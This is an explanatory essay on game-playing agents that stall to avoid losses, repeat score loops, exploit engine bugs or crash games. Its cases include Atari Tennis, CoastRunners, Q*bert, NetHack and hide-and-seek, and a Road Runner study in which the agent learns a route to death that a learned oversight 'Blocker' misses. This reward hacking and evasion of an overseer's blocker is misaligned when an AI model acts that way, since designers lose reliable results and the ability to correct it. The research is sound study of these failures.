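The calculations so far apply to an agent that can judge where each choice leads. A planning search can evaluate outcomes only up to its horizon, so it may delay a loss in ways that make the final result worse. Berliner called this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973).

Chess programs of the time searched a fixed number of plies, or moves by one side, and then scored the position, largely by counting pieces. Before scoring, they played out any captures to avoid stopping halfway through an exchange. A threat that began with a non-capturing move just beyond the search depth had no effect on the score.

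*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives the example of a White bishop that Black is about to win. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells it in modern notation. The bishop stands on a4, where a pawn attacks it. If it retreats to b3, Black traps it by pushing another pawn to c4. If a pawn is worth 1 point, a bishop 3 and a rook 5, White loses 3 points by losing the bishop straight away, ignoring any pawn White might get in return.

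A program that searches three plies finds an option that looks better. White pushes a pawn to e5, Black takes it, and the bishop retreats to b3. The search stops there, and the program does not examine Black's reply, the pawn move to c4, because it is not a capture. White therefore appears to lose only one pawn.

On the next turn, the threat to the bishop is back within the horizon. The program now gives up a rook for a Black bishop, a net loss of 2, because this again leaves time for the retreat to b3 just before the search stops. When Black finally traps the bishop, White has lost 6 instead of 3. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

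Richard Greenblatt's chess program reduced the problem by checking its preferred line two plies further. This extra search is enough to find the pawn move to c4, but not a threat that takes another two moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon was not an adequate solution.

Much deeper search has nevertheless fixed this problem in many positions. Friedel describes an endgame in which many older programs would give up four pawns, one after another, to postpone the loss of a rook, turning a certain win into a draw. In 2020, he tried to recreate the mistake with a modern engine, but it won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move.

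### Two reasons for stalling

The bishop's retreat and the 40% player's pause both delay a loss, but only the pause serves the program's objective. A longer search would stop the chess program from giving away a pawn and a rook, because doing so leaves it with less material. It would not stop the 40% player from pausing, because with w = l = 1, playing on is worth −0.2 before discounting and stalling is worth 0.

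A check that Knox and colleagues propose for finding loopholes can show whether a stall comes from the agent's objective or from its search or learning. It compares the return from the whole episode with the return from an episode that is as similar as possible but leaves out the suspicious behaviour. If the episode with the stall scores higher, the objective favours stalling. If it scores lower, the search or learning is at fault. Playfun's objective probably favoured its final pause in Tetris, even though its short search had helped to fill the screen.

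Whether delaying a certain loss is the best move can depend on whether the discount is part of the objective. Delay reduces the discounted penalty but leaves the undiscounted penalty unchanged. For tasks with a natural end, such as a car journey, Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of the objective and treat it as an aid to learning. On that view, an agent that drags out a lost game is short-sighted, much like the chess program. But an agent that can stall for ever avoids the loss with or without discounting.

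## Trained agents that stall or avoid finishing the game

Playfun stalled in its first game of Tetris, whereas a reinforcement learning agent finds that strategy by trial and error, often over millions of frames. The best-documented example is in Atari Tennis, where agents learn not to serve because playing loses points. The well-known cases in Road Runner and CoastRunners look similar, but those agents repeated part of the game because it earned more points than moving on, not to avoid a loss.

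### Refusing to serve in Tennis

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained two agents, Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, on 61 Atari games. Rainbow combines six improvements to an earlier learner called DQN, and Rainbow-IQN is their extension of Rainbow. Both learn to estimate the reward that will follow each action and generally take the action with the highest estimate.

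In Tennis, an agent that presses buttons at random loses many more points than it wins. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents therefore learn to do nothing, for instance by never serving. The average scores show how well this works:

| Player | Average score in Tennis |
|---|---|
| Random play | −23.92 |
| Usual human baseline | −8.3 |
| Rainbow-IQN after 10 million frames | −3.19 |
| Rainbow-IQN after 50 million frames | −0.02 |
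| Rainbow-IQN after 200 million frames | −0.03 |
| Rainbow after 200 million frames | 0 |

Both agents beat the human baseline by about eight points while hardly playing. A point won and a point lost count equally, so refusing to serve is better for any agent that expects to lose more points than it wins. Refusing also deprives the agent of practice, which may be why Rainbow-IQN did not improve after another 150 million frames.

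The same thing happened in Pitfall, another game in which early exploration mostly loses points. Rainbow averaged exactly 0 by doing nothing, which was better than random play (−265) but far below the human baseline (6,464).

Bellemare and colleagues added a frame limit for such games, but according to Toromanoff and colleagues, agents learn to do nothing even with a limit, and a match that never started still scores zero when time runs out.

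Some agents sit idle because they have not learned how to start the game, rather than to avoid a loss. In Breakout and many other games, the player has to press a particular button, usually Fire, to start or to continue after losing a life. Until an agent learns this, it can sit still for a long time, filling its memory with useless experience. Waiting gains it nothing, and it would score more if it pressed the button.

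### A Go program that passed for ever

*Specification Gaming Examples* lists a reimplementation of AlphaGo that "learns to pass forever if passing is an allowed move". The source is a 2018 talk, *A Funny Thing Happened On The Way to Reimplementing AlphaGo in Go*, which the entry dates to 2019. In it, Chew (2018) described how a small team rebuilt AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, in the programming language Go.

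AlphaZero's neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses both to choose a move. The program learns by repeatedly playing against itself, training the network on those games, and testing the new version against the old one.

The transcript of Chew's slides does not mention passing, so the detail probably comes from the talk itself. The entry does not give the board size, the scoring rule or the number of games, which would help explain what happened.

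Under the normal rules of Go, players can't pass indefinitely, because two passes in a row end the game. White also receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* explains that if Black passes early, White can pass too and win on komi. A program trained with this scoring should therefore learn to place stones rather than pass at the start.

The reimplementation may have let games continue after two passes, or "forever" may mean that it passed in every game. If an endless or empty game counted as a draw, a losing player could avoid defeat by passing. But this would not explain why both sides kept passing, because one side's gain is the other's loss. If one player is better off with a draw, the other is better off playing on. At best, two evenly matched players would have no reason to prefer either.

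Alternatively, training may have reinforced an early habit of passing. If the first version of the network passed often, its games would have given the next version many passes and few good moves to learn from. The program would then be passing because it had learned badly, even though playing on might be better. The entry and the slides don't show which explanation is right.

### Dying to repeat a level in Road Runner

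In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote chasing it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that learning agents were already known to find. By dying at the right time, the agent makes the game repeat part of Level 1. It earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

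The agent gives up a life to earn more points. *Specification Gaming Examples* incorrectly summarises this as an agent that kills itself at the end of Level 1 "to avoid losing in level 2", a reason that Saunders and colleagues do not mention.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the repeated section is worth 2,000 points and the agent can earn only 500 on Level 2 in the same time. Dying then earns it 1,500 points more than moving on. Dying is still better if the agent improves enough to earn 1,000 on Level 2, so small improvements bring no benefit. Moving on becomes the better choice only when the agent can earn more than 2,000 there. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy make it worse even though a very different policy would score higher.

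Losing a life also has a downside, because the game may end sooner. But the agent used a discount factor of 0.99, so much of the play it lost by dying would probably have come too late to affect its choice.

#### A human overseer and an automatic blocker

Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn without ever making a mistake that a human overseer considered unacceptable. In Road Runner, they counted losing a life on Level 1 as unacceptable, so if the method worked perfectly, it would also eliminate the exploit.

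For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down version of the game. When the agent chose an action that would have killed the bird, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They adjusted it to block too many actions rather than too few, and it supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

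An early version of the Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker was still stopping the usual exploit, but the agent now ran across the upper edge of the screen into the right-hand corner and stayed there until the coyote killed it.

That position looks quite different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. The agent needed no information about the Blocker to find this weakness. It tried actions partly at random, and when one led to a death that the Blocker missed, the extra points made the agent more likely to repeat it.

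The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained it again. The death rates were:

| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Average frames between deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Such a large improvement from 20 minutes of work suggests that the wrong labels were a major part of the problem. The corrected Blocker still did not stop every death.

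#### Deaths that did not pay

A high death rate alone does not show that an agent is using the exploit. The early Blocker let through several bursts of deaths before 16 million frames, but the agent's reward fell during them. Saunders and colleagues concluded that these were ordinary failures, since the exploit would have raised the reward.

They also trained an agent that received a large penalty for dying on Level 1 but had no Blocker to stop it. The penalty exceeded the best total return for an episode by 15,000, so dying could never benefit the agent. The agent still died at a low rate that did not seem to be falling towards zero. At times it got stuck with a policy that killed the bird quickly and earned large negative rewards.

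An experiment in Pong points to a likely reason. The agent was forbidden to move the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. After learning to avoid this, it still attempted the move 0.012 times per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers turned off learning, and to zero when they also made the agent always take its most probable action. They concluded that the network was forgetting. Once the agent had stopped making the mistake, it no longer encountered the penalty, and later training gradually overwrote what it had learned.

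The human oversight was practical mainly because the agents made mistakes often and early. In Pong, the researchers needed about 120 examples of the forbidden act. The agent produced one for every 166 observations, and each observation took the overseer 0.8 seconds, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. If the agent had made the mistake only once in 100,000 observations, this would have taken 110 days. An exploit that appears only on a later level would also take a long time to block, because someone would have to watch the agent until it got there.

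### The boat that never finished

Most people would say the aim of the racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how OpenAI researchers used this score to train an agent, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

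The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players. OpenAI does not give the underlying scores or name the learning algorithm.

According to OpenAI, the boat scored more by circling in the lagoon than any boat could by completing the course normally, so better racing would not have helped it. In Road Runner, by contrast, an agent that mastered Level 2 might have earned more by moving on.

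A loop that pays r points now and again every T steps, for ever, is worth

r + γᵀr + γ²ᵀr + … = r / (1 − γᵀ)

If each lap takes 50 steps, the loop is worth about 2.5r when γ is 0.99 and about 20r when γ is 0.999. An agent at the finish line would end the race only if the bonus for finishing were larger than this. An agent with a higher γ gives more weight to future laps, so it would need a bigger bonus.

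A later account by DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add to guide a learner towards the real goal. In OpenAI's account, the points were part of the original game. The designers never gave the agent a reward for finishing. They used a score made for human players, who mostly try to finish a race whether or not the score rewards it.

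Nothing in OpenAI's post suggests that the boat was avoiding defeat. As far as the post indicates, the boat would not have lost any points by finishing last.

### Killing the same enemy over and over

Toromanoff and colleagues found a similar loop in the Atari game Elevator Action. Their agent learned to stay on the first floor and repeatedly kill the first enemy, for a small reward each time. Rainbow-IQN learned to score late in training on this game. In games of up to 30 minutes, it averaged 0 points after 50 million frames of training, 43,490 after 100 million and 77,010 after 200 million.

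It is unclear whether this was the best way to score. One version of the paper calls such loops the optimal strategy on some games, while the final version calls them sub-optimal. Toromanoff and colleagues had neither the usual human baseline nor a human world record for Elevator Action, so there is no simple way to check how many points a player could score by going further.

Their training method may also have encouraged the loop. Like many Atari researchers, they clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes training more stable across games with very different scores. A 300-point reward then counts the same as a 1-point reward, so an agent does better with many small rewards than with one large one.

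In Bowling, for example, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock the pins down one at a time. Both agents averaged 29.92 points, barely above the 23.48 for random play. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four later agents that scored between 191 and 247, so the earlier agents did poorly because of how they learned, not because of the game's own scoring.

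In Kangaroo, the agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of exploration, which clipping may have made worse, although the behavior looks much like the Road Runner exploit. The agent had probably never discovered the rewards on the second level. Rainbow's average score of 13,242 was more than four times the human baseline but less than 1% of the world record.

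Like the boat, a pinball agent scored well by repeating a small part of the game. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes how the agent moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over the switch. It never nudged the table hard enough to trigger the tilt penalty.

### Time limits and stuck agents

A loop earns more the longer it runs, so an agent's score can depend heavily on when the researchers stop the game. Most Atari papers of the time used a limit of 30 minutes, while some used five. Toromanoff and colleagues tested the same trained agents under both limits and with almost no limit at all. Rainbow's average scores in four games were:

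| Game | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elevator Action | 13,421 | 85,499 | 85,499 |
| Enduro | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |
| Atlantis | 129,392 | 858,765 | Still scoring after 100 hours |

In Elevator Action, playing six times as long earned about 6.4 times as many points, which is what a loop that scores at a steady rate would produce. Removing the time limit added no points, so the loop apparently stopped earning them after about half an hour. The paper does not explain why.

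In Atlantis, the agent never died, so its score depended mostly on the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that a time limit makes good agents hard to compare, because they all reach it with nearly the same score. It also makes comparisons with human records unfair, since many of those records took several hours to set.

They proposed a standard set of rules called SABER:

- An episode ends when the game is over, and losing a life does not end it early.
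- The agent can use all 18 joystick actions and receives no separate signal about its remaining lives.
- At each step, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the agent's previous action, so memorising a sequence of moves does not work.
- There is no time limit in principle, though the researchers stopped games after 100 hours.
- A game also ends if the agent goes five minutes without receiving any reward.

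The last rule was necessary partly because of a fault in the emulator. BattleZone, and sometimes Yars' Revenge, could get stuck so that even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. Nothing an agent does can make a stuck game continue, so the agent only looks as if it is stalling.

SABER then places each score on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. If an agent can keep scoring indefinitely, its result counts as 200%. On this scale, Rainbow-IQN's median was only 3.5%, even though it beat the world record in four games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* reports medians of about 50% for the two best later agents.

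The five-minute rule saves researchers from waiting for a match that will never start, but it does not remove the reason for stalling. An agent that never serves in Tennis still finishes with 0, which is better than losing. The rule also does not stop a scoring loop, because each lap or kill brings a reward and restarts the five-minute timer. Toromanoff and colleagues used the rule only to test trained agents, so their results do not show how it would affect learning.

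## Faults in the game engine that agents find and use

The boat in CoastRunners and the agent in Elevator Action scored repeatedly in games that worked as built. Other agents have relied on faults in the code, such as a wall that a character can slip through or a level that fails to end. They could do this without any information about bugs because a learning algorithm treats a fault like any other part of the game.

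### From a lucky accident to a habit

A reinforcement learner explores by acting at random and becomes more likely to repeat whatever happens to bring a reward, as OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) explains. Each update to its policy depends on the size of the reward and ignores the reason for it. When a fault pays points, the agent comes to rely on it in three steps:

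1. A random variation in play triggers the fault once, and the score jumps.
2. The update makes the actions that came before the jump more likely.
3. The agent triggers the fault more often, and each success strengthens the habit.

The hard part for an agent is finding a fault by chance in the first place. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, point out that if a reward requires a precise sequence of N actions, the time a random agent needs to find it grows exponentially with N. With the 18 actions of an Atari joystick, a random agent would trigger a fault that takes three exact inputs in a row once in 5,832 attempts on average, and one that takes six once in about 34 million.

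More attempts make up for long odds. If each step has a probability q of triggering the fault, the chance of triggering it at least once in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a fault at each step, it has a 0.1% chance of triggering it in an episode of 1,000 steps and a 2.5% chance in an episode of 25,000 steps. Over 800 episodes, the chance of triggering it at least once is 55% with the short episodes and almost 100% with the long ones. Longer episodes also give the agent time to reach faults on later levels.

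Better exploration can have the same effect by taking the agent to unusual situations. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the 1987 dungeon game NetHack. It achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate without ever leaving the first level. The agent hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the game's hero hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. When a monster next to the hero happened to look like the Oracle, the software that checked the task recorded a success.

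Earlier algorithms had not found this trick in the same environment. The researchers had given their agent an extra reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress in NetHack, and they suspected that this reward led the agent to rarer parts of the game. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

An agent's earlier training can affect whether it gets stuck exploiting a fault. In Minecraft, a player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough sees the item appear without having made it. The item is useless, but OpenAI's reward function counted it. According to Dharna and colleagues, an agent that had first learned from a broad range of human play collected the reward for a phantom crafting table and never learned to make a pickaxe, which requires a real one. Another agent, whose earlier training concentrated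 on the first few minutes of human games, did not get stuck this way because it already tended to make real tables, which led to larger rewards later.

### The blinking platforms in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing the colour of each one to complete the level, while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games with a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s. The network has about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, and each round of training changes them as follows:

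1. The program makes 798 copies of the network and adds small random changes to the numbers in each.
2. Each copy plays one episode of up to 25,000 steps.
3. The program ranks the copies by score and moves the network towards the best 50, giving more weight to those with higher ranks.

The paper's formula gives the top copy about 8% of the total weight and the fiftieth 0.02%. The weight depends only on rank, so a copy that happens to score a million points has no more influence than any other copy that ranks first. The network will keep exploiting a fault only if copies that trigger it keep ranking near the top in later rounds.

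The randomness is in the network rather than in its individual actions. Each copy always takes the action it rates highest, so it plays a whole episode in one slightly unusual style. This makes it easier to find, by chance, behaviour that works only if the agent keeps it up for a while.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks per game, each for the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors, and then tested each network in 30 games. They did the same with a more elaborate evolution strategy that OpenAI had published. The average scores in Q*bert, with the standard deviation across the 30 games, were:

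| Training run | Simple evolution strategy | OpenAI's evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Worst | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The highest average score comes from a fault in the game. The agent completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game then makes the platforms blink instead of moving on to the second round, and the agent quickly collects close to a million points before the episode reaches its limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happens.

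The same network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, so it found the fault in only eight. The games differed only in a random wait of up to 30 steps at the start. Eight scores of about 980,000 and 22 of a few thousand would give almost exactly the average and spread in the table. Neither of the other two training runs has an average nearly as high, so the exploit was uncommon across runs.

Another Q*bert agent found a loop that doesn't depend on a bug. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life, but the kill brings enough points to earn an extra life, so it can repeat this indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let episodes continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. They do not report in how many training runs an agent found this loop.

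### Slipping through walls and surfing on boxes

In OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), a competition to train agents for Sonic the Hedgehog levels they had never seen, one policy learned to slip through the walls of a level. It exploited a fault in collision detection, the code that stops objects from passing through each other. This let it keep moving right, which raised its score. OpenAI presents this as an example of reward functions producing odd behaviour, but moving right is usually a sensible goal in Sonic, so the collision code seems at least as much to blame. The announcement shows the behaviour in a video but does not report how often it occurred.

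A much better documented case is the hide-and-seek game that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues built in a physics simulator for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. At each step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. The agents can grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each 240-step episode, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

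Both teams learned by playing against each other, and each new strategy gave the other team a reason to change:

| Approximate episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

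Baker and colleagues had expected locked ramps to be the final stage, but the seekers then learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" to the shelter. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allows this even when the agent is off the ground. If the agent grabs the box beneath it as it moves, the box moves too.

The surfing appeared after about 91 billion steps of play. At the speed Baker and colleagues report for the earlier stages, that would take around four days on their computers. A smaller experiment could easily have missed it. With batch sizes of 8,000 or 16,000, compared with their usual 64,000, training did not get even as far as the locked ramps. (The batch size is the amount of experience that goes into each update.)

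Hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at a particular angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. According to Packt Hub's summary of the captions on OpenAI's videos, seekers learned to launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle. Neither account gives the amount of training these tricks took.

Before the researchers penalised leaving the play area, hiders learned to run away for the rest of the episode, which was close to stalling. According to Packt Hub, this happened in rare cases and the hiders carried a box, but Dharna and colleagues describe hiders running backwards behind a wall and always winning. The final version of the game subtracts 10 points from agents that go too far outside an 18-metre square.

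### Levels that do not end

Montezuma's Revenge is a maze of rooms in which points are rare, so researchers often use it to test exploration. Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player can collect valuables for a short time before the next level starts. A bug can stop the next level from starting, which lets the player keep collecting.

The program in *Go-Explore* (2019) found this bug using only random actions. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, each identified by an image of the screen shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels. It picks a promising situation, restores the saved game, and presses random buttons for 100 steps, usually repeating the previous button. It adds any new situation it reaches to the archive. If it reaches a known situation with a higher score, the new route replaces the old one.

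This stage uses no neural network, but the archive still tends to keep routes that use the bug. A route that stays in the treasure room returns to familiar screens with more points each time, so it replaces routes that reached the same screens without the bug. The researchers removed the routes that used the bug before training a neural network on the rest.

Saved games probably made the bug easier to find. Go-Explore could return to the treasure room any number of times and try again from there, whereas each Q*bert agent had to start from the beginning.

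*First return, then explore* (2020) describes a fault in the Atari software that worked against the agent. When the score in Montezuma's Revenge passes one million, it rolls over to zero, and the software reports a reward of minus one million. An agent that learned from this signal would have a strong reason to stop scoring just short of a million. The researchers corrected the fault because the human record is 1.2 million.

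The other fault keeps a player on the last life from advancing to the next level. One version of Go-Explore had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, since dying carried no penalty. It therefore often reached the treasure room on its last life and could go no further. The researchers responded by ending each episode at the first death.

### A new bug in 2026

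Most of the documented cases are several years old. The game exploits in *AI Finds A Way*, for example, come from work published between 2016 and 2024. A recent exception is a previously undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge that Mhammedi and Cohan came across in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026).

The bug is in a room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the player jumps left from the rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game uses up the key and awards points, as if the player had opened a door. A new key later appears in the first room, so the player can fetch it and repeat the trick indefinitely.

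Mhammedi and Cohan's program runs many copies of the game at once, each taking mostly random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the surviving copy with the highest score. Ties go to the copy in the least familiar situation. A copy that keeps using the bug would therefore always be chosen, and the program would soon fill up with its duplicates, all stuck on the same level.

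To prevent this, the program checks every reward. It compares part of the screen with stored pictures of the room, then checks the last four frames for a jump off the rope. If both match, it treats the copy as dead. With this rule, the search averaged 98,249 points. Policies trained on the routes it found averaged 196,312, compared with 43,791 for the earlier Go-Explore method under comparable conditions.

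The check works only because someone noticed the bug and described it precisely. It would not catch a different fault in another room.

### Nudging the pinball table

Some exploits do not depend on a clear error. The pinball agent kept its ball rolling over a scoring switch by nudging the table, which real pinball machines also allow up to a limit. The possible weakness in the Atari game is that small nudges can control the ball so well.

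The score alone would not have revealed that the network was leaving the pinball flippers idle, since it was higher than a human player's. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) used a method that works backwards through the network from the chosen action to calculate how much each pixel of the screen contributed to the choice. The resulting heatmaps can be compared with the game as it unfolds. In one example, the network's choice depended mainly on the ball and on the trigger for a bonus life. The heatmaps show which parts of the screen affected a decision, but a person still has to notice that the flippers are idle.

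### Faults in a learned simulation

Some agents train in a simulation that is a neural network. In Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), one network compressed the screen of the shooting game Doom into a short list of numbers, and another, called M, learned to predict how those numbers would change. A small controller then learned to dodge fireballs in M's version of the game, without playing the original.

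The controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing, and sometimes it moved in a way that extinguished a fireball that had begun to form. The real game has no rule that allows this. M, the learned model of the game, had been trained only on a sample of ordinary play, and the controller had steered it into situations where its predictions were wrong.

The controller also received M's internal state as an input. This made M's weaknesses easier to find, because the controller had something closer to a view of the game engine's memory than an ordinary player, who sees only the screen.

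Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the simulation less predictable. M produces a range of possible next states and picks one at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a very low temperature, M is almost deterministic and its monsters never shoot. The conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that policies trained at this temperature usually scored a perfect 2,100 in the simulation but did worse than random play in the real game.

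At a higher temperature, a movement that stops a fireball once may not stop the next one, so the controller gains more from learning to dodge. The higher temperature also makes the simulated game harder than the real one. If the temperature is too high, the controller learns very little, because its actions hardly affect what happens.

### The key that came back

In Montezuma's Revenge, the same behaviour has been described as both an exploit and ordinary play. Salimans and Chen trained an agent using a single recorded game, starting it near the end of the recording and gradually moving the starting point back. The agent scored 74,500, more than the 71,500 in the recording. It waited for a key it had already taken to reappear, which had not happened in the recorded game.

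The notes that accompanied the code, which jperl reproduces in *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, describe the agent as exploiting "a flaw in the emulator". In their December 2018 paper, Salimans and Chen call the same event "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". Mhammedi and Cohan also call it a feature, because a player sometimes has to wait for the first room's key, which some levels require more than once.

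That is good evidence that the game's makers intended the key to return, but it does not show that they intended everything an agent can do with it. In some of Mhammedi and Cohan's highest-scoring policies, the agent walks back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key reappears, because this can be faster than collecting keys from distant rooms.

The agent's behaviour and reward were the same under both descriptions. What changed was the researchers' knowledge of the game.

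A related dispute is whether the fault lies in the reward or in the game. Dharna and colleagues separate the two but accept that the boundary is fuzzy. One of their examples is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents' rewards rose during training because they had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their troops, and StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought well for them. The rising rewards had made it look as if the agents were learning to fight.

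Because the researchers changed the software so that the built-in player no longer stepped in, Dharna and colleagues count the case as a fault in the environment. They add that it would count as a fault in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving. The classification here depends on which repair the researchers chose, and the agents' behaviour would have been the same either way.

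### Whether using a bug is good play

If an agent's objective is its score, using a bug to raise that score meets the objective. Like Murphy, Chrabaszcz and colleagues listed the discovery of bugs among their method's achievements. The hide-and-seek researchers presented box surfing in their paper as a stage in the development of tool use, but in OpenAI's post on the experiment they warned that agents often exploit the physics engine "in an unintended way".

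The argument is sound when the score in that program is all anyone wants. It does not apply to the Doom agent, which was supposed to do well in the real game and failed there. The Minecraft agent also did badly by its own objective, because the phantom table kept it from earning the larger rewards that a real table would have brought.

The Q*bert result is harder to judge. The blinking platforms produced a real score in the real game, and the best network's average was about 20 times higher than the best result from OpenAI's strategy. But researchers usually compare Atari scores to find out which method learns better, and most of this difference came from eight games in which the network happened to trigger a fault. It did poorly in the other 22 of its 30 games, so someone who read only the average would wrongly conclude that it usually played brilliantly.

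Mhammedi and Cohan blocked the bug in the skull room of Montezuma's Revenge, although it would have brought unlimited points, because it kept the search from exploring the rest of the game. They let their policies wait for the key, which also brings points without much exploration, because they considered this part of the game. They used the score to measure progress through the game and stopped trusting it where points no longer reflected progress.

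## Crashing the game so that no loss is recorded

Crashing the game can help a program if the experiment penalizes losses but not unfinished matches. A crash earns no points, unlike the bugs that agents exploited in Q*bert and Montezuma's Revenge.

The fullest account of agents crashing a game to avoid a recorded loss comes from Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008). In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, they evolved computer players for Rise of Atlantis, a strategy game under development at the Technical University of Braunschweig. They wanted cheap automatic testers that would find flaws in the rules. Several of the players developed ways to crash the game.

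### Evolving players for Rise of Atlantis

Rise of Atlantis is a turn-based game set in a pre-industrial world with some fantasy elements. Each player commands heroes, who are single characters, and troops, which are groups of people hired in settlements. Every person eats one unit of food per turn. A troop also costs one piece of gold per person per turn, and a hero costs 100.

The programs sent their orders to a game server and received only the information a human player would have had. They had no access to the server's code, so they could affect the game only through their orders.

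Three groups of six or seven undergraduates each spent three months building a different type of player:

- In the Swarm AI, each unit decides for itself. Hunger, loneliness, curiosity, fear and anger make some actions more likely than others, and the unit picks one at random.
- The Councillor AI works like a cabinet. Councillors for war, infrastructure, expansion and resources each keep a list of wishes, and the program assigns units and goods to the most important ones.
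- The Reactive AI looks for situations such as enemies on the border or a shortage of resources, and responds to the most urgent.

The player's genes are numbers that control details such as how strongly hunger affects a Swarm unit or how high a councillor's wishes rank. Evolution changed only these numbers.

Salge and colleagues selected players by match results because they had no formula for how good a player was. They started with 128 random players, paired them at random and deleted the loser of each match. When only 32 were left, they bred new players from randomly chosen pairs of survivors, combining the parents' genes and changing about one gene at random. They repeated this for about 24 hours of computing time.

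After twenty generations, the players were already significantly better than random ones. One had found a way to grow exponentially by farming grain. It hired as many troops as possible and sent them all to harvest. The troops ate some of the grain, and the player sold the rest at the nearest settlement to pay for more troops.

Falling prices didn't stop this, even though the villagers could never use so much grain, because grain normally sold for only two pieces of gold and no price could fall below one. At that minimum, a worker who harvests three units can eat one, sell one to cover a turn's wages and sell the third for profit, however much grain the village already has. The strategy disappeared completely when Salge and colleagues changed the minimum price.

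### A troop of zero people

The grain strategy helped a player win. The crash that Salge and colleagues found most memorable stopped the match altogether, and it took several steps:

1. The player leaves a hero without food for a long time. The hero comes close to death and becomes less efficient at everything.
2. The starving hero hires a troop in a settlement. The number of people hired depends on the hero's efficiency, and it can come out as zero.
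3. The game creates the troop anyway, with its count of people set to 0.
4. The game registers a death in the troop, for instance from bad health, and lowers the count to −1.
5. The game erases a troop when a death brings its count to exactly 0. This count has already passed 0, and further deaths only take it further away, so the troop stays.
6. The troop enters a battle, and the game crashes while simulating it.

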